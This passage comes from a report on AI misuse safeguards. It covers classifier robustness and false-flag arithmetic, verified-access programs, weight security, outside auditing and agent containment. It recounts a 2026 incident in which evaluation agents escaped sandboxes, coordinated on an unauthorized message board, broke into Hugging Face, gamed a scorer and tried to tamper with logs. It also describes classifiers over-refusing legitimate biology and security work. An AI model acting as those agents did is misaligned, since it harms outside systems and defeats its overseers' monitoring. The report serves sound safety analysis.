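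A second version used smaller models and a list of rules about chemical weapons. It stopped more than 95% of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The low refusal rate was therefore measured on a different system from the one people attacked for thousands of hours.

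*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, developed after further testing showed that judging questions and answers separately left gaps. An exchange classifier now judges each answer together with the question that led to it. To save compute, a two-stage cascade runs a lightweight classifier on every exchange and a more demanding one only on exchanges the first finds suspicious. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, which adds almost no compute because it uses numbers the main model has already computed. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system averages the scores from the probe and the second classifier with nearly equal weight.

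| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large cost saving is credible. The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few serious bypasses. If the final system had been only as robust as the older one, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but experts working outside the bounty program did find some for the two-stage cascade. The paper also compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38%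 reported in 2025, but the table gives a rate of 0.073% for the older system, which suggests a much smaller improvement.

The researchers trained the probe and the separate classifiers on the same kind of examples, but on attack attempts the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers did, and it used less compute. This supports combining layers that work from different information.

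Nearly all these figures come from the company that sells the model. Outside evidence about the industry is less favorable. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had 10 attempts, and the research organization FAR.AI found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that several frontier models fell short of a minimal standard. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, says some developers have begun to explore methods for converting such tests into estimates of residual risk. The evidence that carefully built classifiers stop most of the attacks testers try is therefore good, but the evidence about how much they reduce actual harm is much weaker.

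### A hundred harmful requests in ten million

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier is wrong about most of what it flags. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the classifier detects, and f its false positive rate. The probability that a flagged request is harmful is:

P(harmful | flagged) = d·h / (d·h + f·(1 − h))

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It produces 95 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

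A second stage can remove most of the false flags. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false flags remain, so nearly half are correct. At five minutes per flag, human reviewers would need about 16 hours to check them, compared with 840 hours for the first stage's output. But the service would miss 14 or 15 harmful requests instead of five.

This calculation assumes that the 90% and 1% rates hold for the requests that the first stage flagged. A developer who measured them on ordinary traffic is assuming that the two stages make their mistakes independently. That is unlikely, because if one classifier wrongly flags a toxicologist's question, another often will too. If the second stage keeps 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, 1,000 of them remain and only about one flag in 13 is correct. The developer should measure both rates on requests that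 the first stage flagged.

In the cascade by Cunningham and colleagues, the first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05%. In 10 million requests, that would be 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the requests were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes, though hardly any users would encounter one. The probe can escalate so many requests because an escalation doesn't inconvenience the user.

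Reviewers can also look for accounts with several flags, but false flags are not spread randomly across users. If they were, someone who made 100 requests would have less than a one in 6,000 chance of getting three, and three flags would be a strong reason to investigate. In practice, a virologist may quickly get three through ordinary work. A rule that counts flags will therefore find many of the people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, so the reviewer needs to know something about the account holder before acting.

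### Legitimate work that resembles an attack

In biology, the same work can prevent harm or cause it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Someone who wants to cause harm can claim to be doing research of this kind.

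The same problem arises more routinely in cybersecurity, where companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as penetration testing, low-risk dual use such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and benign uses such as fixing known bugs. For the high-risk group, Anthropic says that whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorization. A classifier cannot check either from the text of the conversation alone.

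A cautious developer blocks requests it is unsure about. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through. The classifiers blocked almost all biology requests. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user was told, which is less frustrating than a refusal. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users were affected much more than others, and a biologist might meet the safeguards every day. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complained that Fable refused even to read a blog post on a security topic. Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards.

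Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. The US government placed export controls on the model in response on June 12. Anthropic's own tests indicated that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the researchers had probably reached only the safety margin. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

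Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. In August it rewrote the biology rules in more detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session than before. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws as long as it does not write code to exploit them, so the reduction alone does not show that the classifier is more accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of its less capable Opus 5.

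Better classifiers can shrink the safety margin, but they cannot settle the cases where attackers and defenders send the same words. For those, the right decision depends on who is likely to be asking. Let p now be the probability that the person is an attacker, H the harm done by helping an attacker, and C the cost of turning away a legitimate user. Blocking is the better choice if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

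Suppose, with invented figures, that helping an attacker write a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to break into a system) does 5,000 units of harm (H), and refusing a legitimate user does 1 unit (C). If one in 1,000 anonymous requesters is an attacker, answering does 5 units of expected harm and refusing does about 1, so the developer should refuse. If one in 100,000 vetted security professionals is an attacker, answering them does only 0.05 units of expected harm, so the developer should help. For help with a biological weapon, H might be 10 million, and the developer should then refuse both groups.

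### Verified access

OpenAI began to separate these groups in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) combined baseline safeguards for everyone with a pilot program for people who defend computer systems. In April, OpenAI added tiers for users willing to prove that they are defenders, and gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained further for security work. TechInformed reports that the program was to grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The most permissive model went first to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers, because OpenAI saw a greater risk of misuse and expected to have less visibility into how people used it. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a successor in May.

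Anthropic instead offers one model under two levels of safeguard. Fable is for the general public. Mythos is the same model with some of the classifiers relaxed, and only vetted organizations can use it. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest of several releases of the pair. Security teams apply through a Cyber Verification Program and scientists through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Each program relaxes only the safeguards that get in the way of its own field, so a biologist's account keeps its safeguards against hacking.

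OpenAI's design requires separate testing of the specially trained model, and anyone who obtains that model also gets its permissiveness. With Anthropic's design, the company can apply most of its test results to both versions and withdraw permission by switching a classifier back on. But the public version has all the capabilities of the restricted one, so if the classifiers fail, any user could gain access to them. Preventing misuse therefore depends far more on the classifiers than it would with a less capable model.

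A developer can also give people the results of a capability without giving them access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that scans a customer's code with Mythos and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't ask the model for anything else, and a person must approve each patch. This works for narrow, repeatable tasks but would suit a penetration tester poorly. The key check is whether the customer owns the code, because attackers want lists of flaws in other people's programs.

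### Identity, account security and fairness

With tiered access, people can use a false identity to get around the classifiers. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models' capabilities have used thousands of fake accounts, which suggests that a determined group can easily get past ordinary registration. Stricter checks take time and may need information that the developer does not have. When the export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

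Even a perfect identity check only verifies the person who applied, and someone else may be using the account a month later. Anyone who steals a vetted user's password gets the same relaxed safeguards. This risk grows with the number of accounts. Suppose each vetted account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen each year. With 40 accounts, there is about a 4% chance of at least one theft in a year. With 5,000 accounts, the developer should expect about five. A large program therefore needs phishing-resistant logins, short-lived keys and close monitoring of vetted accounts.

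That monitoring conflicts with confidentiality. Banks and hospitals often insist that a supplier keep none of their data, which would leave little to review later. Anthropic is building a system in which customers store the records on their own cloud infrastructure, automated checks run on them there, and customers do any human review by default. This should work well against misuse by a rogue employee, but it offers much less protection when the customer itself is responsible. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, so the safeguards on their use have to work almost entirely in real time.

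Small access programs are easier to secure, but they leave more defenders out. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations in April, which Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted with OpenAI's attempt to reach many more defenders. Anthropic later extended its program to about 150 further organizations in more than fifteen countries, but at launch Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. The usual criteria for access also favor large, well-connected applicants. A bank's legal department can complete the application, but a volunteer who maintains software the bank depends on may have no employer or certificate to show. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, which pay for use of its models but don't by themselves verify anyone.

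Excluding defenders from access is a security problem as well as a moral one, because attackers can target them without using the same model. Allowing individuals to apply helps, and OpenAI does this with automated identity checks. A developer could also accept a public record of past work or a reference from a verified organization as proof, tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, and let them appeal to a person.

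### Settings and signs of trouble

Each step involves a choice that the developer can get wrong in either direction.

| Step | Choice | Signs of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | How much proof to require for each tier | Qualified applicants give up, or misuse comes from accounts that passed |
| Classifiers | How wide to make the safety margin | Reviewers uphold many appeals, or find dangerous answers that no classifier flagged |
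| Trained refusal | Whether to refuse, answer in part or ask about the purpose | Users reword harmless questions until the model answers |
| Response to a flag | Whether to refuse, switch to a weaker model or only record the flag | Users abandon tasks halfway, or flagged users finish dangerous ones |
| Later review | How long to keep data and who examines it | The data expires before anyone opens the flag |
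| Account action | Whether to warn, restrict or close | Staff often reverse closures, or closed accounts return under new names |

Appeals may rise because a filter has become too broad, because the service has more users, or because attackers have learned to appeal. A developer can learn more from the share of blocked requests that users appeal and the share of appeals that reviewers uphold than from the total number of appeals. Many people never appeal, though, so the developer should also review a random sample of blocked requests.

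Unread flags are relatively easy to measure, and a backlog does lasting damage when records expire before anyone reads them. If 300 flags arrive each day and the staff can handle 200, about a third will eventually expire unread, however long the retention period. Possible remedies are hiring more reviewers, improving the second stage of screening, or raising the threshold for flagging. Leaving the threshold where it is makes it a matter of chance which flags get read, so it is less cautious than it may look. Staged test requests will show how long a reviewer takes to respond.

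Providers learn least from users who leave, because those users stop generating data. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests among models, said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Some users may move to another guarded service, which does little harm. Others may choose an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* names GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as an unguarded model that matches Mythos on benchmarks. This is a strong claim, and IBM sells security products, but the *International AI Safety Report* also placed open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

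Monitoring, revocation and output screening work only while the developer controls the deployment, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, so they work no better on a downloaded model than on a stolen one. Safeguards on a hosted service can therefore prevent only harm that people couldn't do with freely available models and other tools. Anthropic applies this principle in its rules for Fable, which aim to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find and to permit much of the rest. By this standard, helping someone find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but is harmless today because scanners detect it.

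A developer has to change what it blocks as free models improve, but benchmark scores are a poor basis for deciding when, because two models with equal scores may differ greatly in how much they help a beginner through a long task. Before it stops blocking something, the developer should test whether the kind of person it is worried about could complete the whole task with a free model.

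## Protecting model weights while allowing outside scrutiny

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers, account checks and monitors, and can retrain it to refuse far less. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also distribute the unrestricted version at scale. Most other safeguards therefore depend on keeping the weights secure. But this security can also keep out independent testers who would check whether the other safeguards work.

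Stealing a model is attractive because the thief avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it, which costs far less. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

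Let s be the probability that someone steals the weights, G the expected harm while the safeguards work, and U the expected harm once an unguarded copy exists. Then:

expected harm = (1 − s)·G + s·U

Suppose, with invented figures, that the safeguards reduce expected harm from 100 units to 1, that a theft brings it back to 100, and that the chance of theft, s, is 5%. Total expected harm is then 5.95 units, of which 5 come from theft. Making the other safeguards ten times as effective lowers the total only to about 5.1, while halving the chance of theft lowers it to about 3.5. The harm from an actual theft could be small if a government kept the weights for its own research, or much more than 100 units if the thief published them.

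### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. It then defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The last column of the table shows the likely burden on researchers.

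| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates | Very little, since commercial cloud services provide much of it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews | No weights on laptops, stricter rules for remote work |
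| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few authorized people, approval by more than one person, interfaces that make copying difficult | Waiting for approval, less freedom to examine the weights directly |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, strict lists of permitted software | Slower transfers, fewer tools, no personal devices near the weights |
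| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network except for production use, supervised access for everyone | Work in guarded rooms, longer delays when something breaks |

RAND recommends two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The layers have to cover every copy of the weights, because a thief could take a forgotten copy from a poorly protected server without breaching the main one. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which would fall short of SL2.

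The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They disagreed most about measures that would slow research. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should be able to access the weights, but others considered such a small number unnecessary or unworkable.

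A developer can avoid part of this conflict by letting researchers use the weights but not copy them. Most research does not require a copy. A researcher can send prompts, read measurements of the model's internal activity and start further training through an interface that returns only the results.

The experts also argued about limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. They may have disagreed because the effect of a limit depends on how much data a developer needs to send. As a rough example, suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights would then take at least 200 days. A chat service that writes a billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out only 4 gigabytes, so the limit would not affect its customers. But a service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out 4 terabytes, twice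 the size of the weights, and its developer would have to set a separate limit for each group of machines. Any such limit would seriously hinder researchers who regularly move whole saved versions of a model between data centers.

### What Anthropic claims in 2026

Anthropic began applying its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard is meant to limit misuse and, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), to prevent theft of the model weights. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, Anthropic says its goal is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The goal sounds most like RAND's SL3, though Anthropic does not claim any of RAND's levels in the roadmap.

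Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic's policy now requires protection against insiders and recommends SL4 for the industry. However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry recommendations on its own, so the SL4 recommendation is weak evidence of what any company will do.

In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments with extreme security practices and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It gives no figure for the loss, and it put much less effort into the corresponding physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. Trials like these could settle some of the disagreements among RAND's experts, particularly if other developers could see the results.

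No AI developer appears close to meeting SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since set out a first set of requirements for the level, which makes future claims to meet it easier to check.

People can also misuse a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors gained access to Anthropic models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of these models, Mythos Preview, without classifiers that blocked dangerous biology. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic contained that model within 90 minutes of learning about the problem, which it could not have done with a stolen copy. Weight security lets the developer respond after other safeguards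 fail, which may be as valuable as preventing the theft itself.

### What training can still do after a theft

Refusal training teaches a model not to share certain knowledge, but the knowledge is still there if someone steals the weights and removes the refusals. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns. A thief would then have to teach the model that material.

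O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tested what a thief could do with the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods that developers apply after pretraining. 300 million tokens is about 225 million words, or more than 2,000 long books. A lone criminal would struggle to collect so much specialist text, but a government laboratory might not.

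A simpler weakness of filtering is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found it. This matters particularly for agents, which search for documents as part of their work. A thief can connect the stolen model to a search tool without a classifier to inspect the results.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to the largest models. A 6.9-billion-parameter model is small, and a more capable one might infer some of the missing facts from ordinary science. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025, filtering lowered a model's accuracy on questions about harmful topics from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give about 25%. That removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but that advantage was small to begin with.

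Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. Much dangerous biology depends on specialized facts that most users never need. In cybersecurity, finding and fixing a flaw takes most of the knowledge needed to exploit it, so removing that knowledge would also make a model poor at programming. Even in biology, vaccine researchers lose useful help, and a filtered model may be worse at recognizing requests for dangerous information. A developer could use a separate, unfiltered model to recognize these requests, but would then have a second set of weights to protect.

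Filtering can therefore reduce U, the harm after a theft, but not to the level of a guarded model. It is most useful where the dangerous knowledge is rare and hard to collect.

### Open-weight release

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can get them without stealing them. This has considerable benefits. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. A small business can adapt it cheaply and keep using the same version for years. Defenders excluded from a restricted access program can use it without asking permission.

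Open weights also help researchers. Anwar and colleagues could train a model to evade a monitor, and then try to repair the model, because its weights were open. Outsiders can examine an open model's internal activity, repeat each other's experiments and look for faults that the developer missed. Open release therefore removes much of the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny, although outsiders still may not know how the developer trained the model or uses its other models internally.

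The main risk of releasing a model's weights is that the developer cannot recall copies from thousands of computers. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A model that is kept closed may not stay closed, however. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

Before releasing a model's weights openly, the developer has to test what the model could do after someone has retrained it. OpenAI researchers did this in 2025 by training the open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They found that the retrained model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3 and not much more capable than other open models, which suggests that releasing gpt-oss added little risk.

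Such a test covers only the tools that exist at the time. Someone may later connect the same weights to a better search system or agent program, so a developer should leave a margin for improvements it cannot foresee. The benefits of openness likely outweigh the risks for models with little dangerous capability. But a developer cannot justify releasing a model's weights on the grounds that its classifiers and account checks make it safe.

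### Why security keeps testers out

RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes access that the organization has approved, and its measures for Security Level 4 (SL4) include preventing third-party access. An independent evaluator is a third party with approved access. Each evaluator is another person an attacker could bribe, and usually has another laptop and password to steal.

Keeping evaluators out leaves the public with only the developer's word that its safeguards work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that published information cannot replace outside verification, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

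Developers can choose among three main kinds of access.

| Access | What evaluators can test | What they may miss | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries over the internet | The model's answers and dangerous capabilities | How the developer uses and monitors the model internally | Stolen login details |
| Deeper access in a secured setting | Internal activity, unreleased versions, the effect of further training | Problems in systems outside the agreed setting | Theft of data during the visit |
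| Evaluators embedded in the company | Live monitors and permissions, staff accounts, internal records | Anything the company successfully hides | Confidential knowledge that evaluators remember |

Query access is the easiest to provide, and most outside evaluations have used it. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and revoke the evaluator's account at any time. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not enough time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

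Query access also leaves evaluators unsure whether the model they tested is the one customers use. Anthropic has a prototype, intended for its own security, that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Such a check may partly solve this problem if outsiders could run it, because they could then detect a substituted model.

Giving evaluators deeper access to a model can be less risky in a secured room than over the internet. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that remote access to a model's internals exposes the developer if the evaluator's network is insecure. An attacker who broke in through that network might steal the weights or insert a hidden fault. On site, the evaluator can use the company's computers, while the company records the evaluator's activity and checks any material before it leaves. European Central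 Bank inspectors have a similar arrangement, working in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, where they can read relevant systems but not change them.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works much like an employee, usually in the developer's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses, including agent activity that the monitoring did not cover. METR considered one flaw far from obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator with only query access would probably have missed it.

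A second assessment followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. Being on site was useful, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

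The chief executives of both companies have since promised more access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team and giving it ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Anthropic has also set itself a December 15, 2026 deadline to propose how governments can support such access, including who pays the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

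Continuous access has a clear advantage over periodic visits because a three-week assessment once a year covers about 6% of the year, and the developer may replace its model or rewrite its monitor soon afterward. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have continuous access, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and cover internal monitoring, the restrictions on agents, and alignment. They also recommend that the developer provide any information evaluators request unless it gives a specific reason for refusing.

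No earlier trial of an outside assessment of sandboxes and agent permissions has been found. Developers may be especially reluctant to allow one, because the details an evaluator needs to judge a sandbox could help someone trying to get through it. Failures of these safeguards let internal agents reach other companies' systems in 2026, so an evaluator who sees only the monitoring would miss an important part of the risk.

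Embedded evaluators don't need to be able to copy the weights, so they can use the same kind of interface that makes copying difficult for employees. It is harder to control what evaluators learn, because limits on data transfers cannot prevent every leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some valuable techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

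Developers can restrict what evaluators do after an evaluation ends. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and AI evaluators could agree to a similar wait before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest that strong restrictions could make evaluators less of a risk in this respect than employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival. That seems reasonable, but few people are qualified for the work, and a long wait would discourage some of them.

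Evaluators who spend years at a developer may become too sympathetic to it. Rotating them reduces this risk, but each newcomer has to learn how the company works. If there are too few evaluators to rotate, colleagues who do not work at the developer can review the findings. Either way, an evaluator's pay should not depend on the result.

### The nuclear precedent

The nuclear industry has dealt with a similar conflict for decades and found safety knowledge easier to share than security knowledge. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, plant operators from around the world formed an association to review each other's plants and exchange reports of failures. Countries in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety submit reports for other members to review. The industry shares far less about its guards, alarms and barriers.

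Reporting a security weakness carries a risk that reporting an accident hazard does not, because attackers can use the information. If one plant reports that a type of valve sticks in cold weather, others can replace theirs, and the report does not make the valves more likely to stick. If the plant reports a gap in its patrols, a thief may get there before the guards close it.

Inspectors can examine secret facilities if both sides agree on limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sends inspectors to agreed "strategic points" within declared sites. The country must approve each inspector and may send an escort. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant, an arrangement closer to what Amodei has promised.

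Findings about AI systems are harder to divide into safety and security. A description of what a monitor misses would help other developers improve their monitors, but it could also help a malicious user, and a future model might learn from it during training. Developers face the same difficulty with their own reports. Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers. It shares the full version with its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

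Redacting evaluators' reports could also hide embarrassing results. Amodei proposed that Anthropic be able to remove security-sensitive or commercially sensitive material from these reports, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Charnock and colleagues would also have the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether anything removed affects the conclusions. The evaluator could then report publicly, for instance, that a monitor missed 30% of staged attempts and that the developer had fixed the largest gap. Details of the attempts would go only to the developer's security staff and, if the staff failed to act, to its board.

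## Containing and monitoring AI agents

Securing a model's weights stops people from taking the model out of the company. But an agent that runs code can act on every system it can reach, so it can cause harm from the inside without anyone stealing it or asking it to do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's containment failed during a test of its models' hacking ability, and the monitors that might have caught the failure were not running.

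### The Hugging Face incident

In the ExploitGym test, an agent has to find a software flaw and use it to retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. Some reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

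The agents gained nothing by continuing to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but they inferred from published material that the scorer would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include.

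Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reached a similar view of the motive in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours, they developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use.

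The independent investigation covered only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, while Redwood Research says the period began on June 26. Both periods exclude OpenAI's first sighting of the problem in May and its response on July 19, so the account of those events comes largely from OpenAI.

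The table shows the state of each safeguard during the test. The results for safeguards that were not in use come from experiments OpenAI ran afterward.

| Safeguard | State during the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Reduced for cyber requests | Some agents still declined to take part |
| Blocking classifiers | Off | Would have flagged the test's high-risk outputs |
| Production system prompt and software around the model | Absent | Can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer |
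| Review of risky actions by a second model | Absent | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Not running on evaluations | Would have paged staff more than a day before the breach |
| Sandboxes and network isolation | In place | Failed |
| Separation between agents | In place | Failed |
| Conventional security monitoring | In place | Raised alerts, but staff let the test continue or restarted it |

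The warnings in the last row matter as much as the absent safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

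On July 4, heavy agent activity brought down a shared service. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it, rebuilt it, and unknowingly erased the message board. The leaders handling the incident did not understand what the board was or why it mattered. Evaluations restarted on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

The alert that led responders to end the incident came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, and in the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test.

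### Testing a capability with refusals relaxed

OpenAI had a good reason to reduce refusals. A model that refuses to hack gets a low score on a hacking test even if it is capable of hacking, and the developer then underestimates the safeguards the model needs. But reducing refusals and switching off classifiers removes two of the layers that protect against harm. Containment then has to stop what those layers would have stopped, while the developer is encouraging the model to get through software defenses and giving it an unusually long time to think.

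In the formula for expected harm per task, p × m × H, this raises both p, the chance that the model attempts something harmful, and m, the share of attempts that the other safeguards miss. If the production prompt and software make attacks on infrastructure 100 times rarer, leaving them out makes p 100 times as high. To compensate, containment would have to miss a share of attempts one hundredth as large. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and it measured them with a test it designed after the incident, so the exact factor is unreliable, but there is little doubt that leaving out the prompt and software makes attacks more common.

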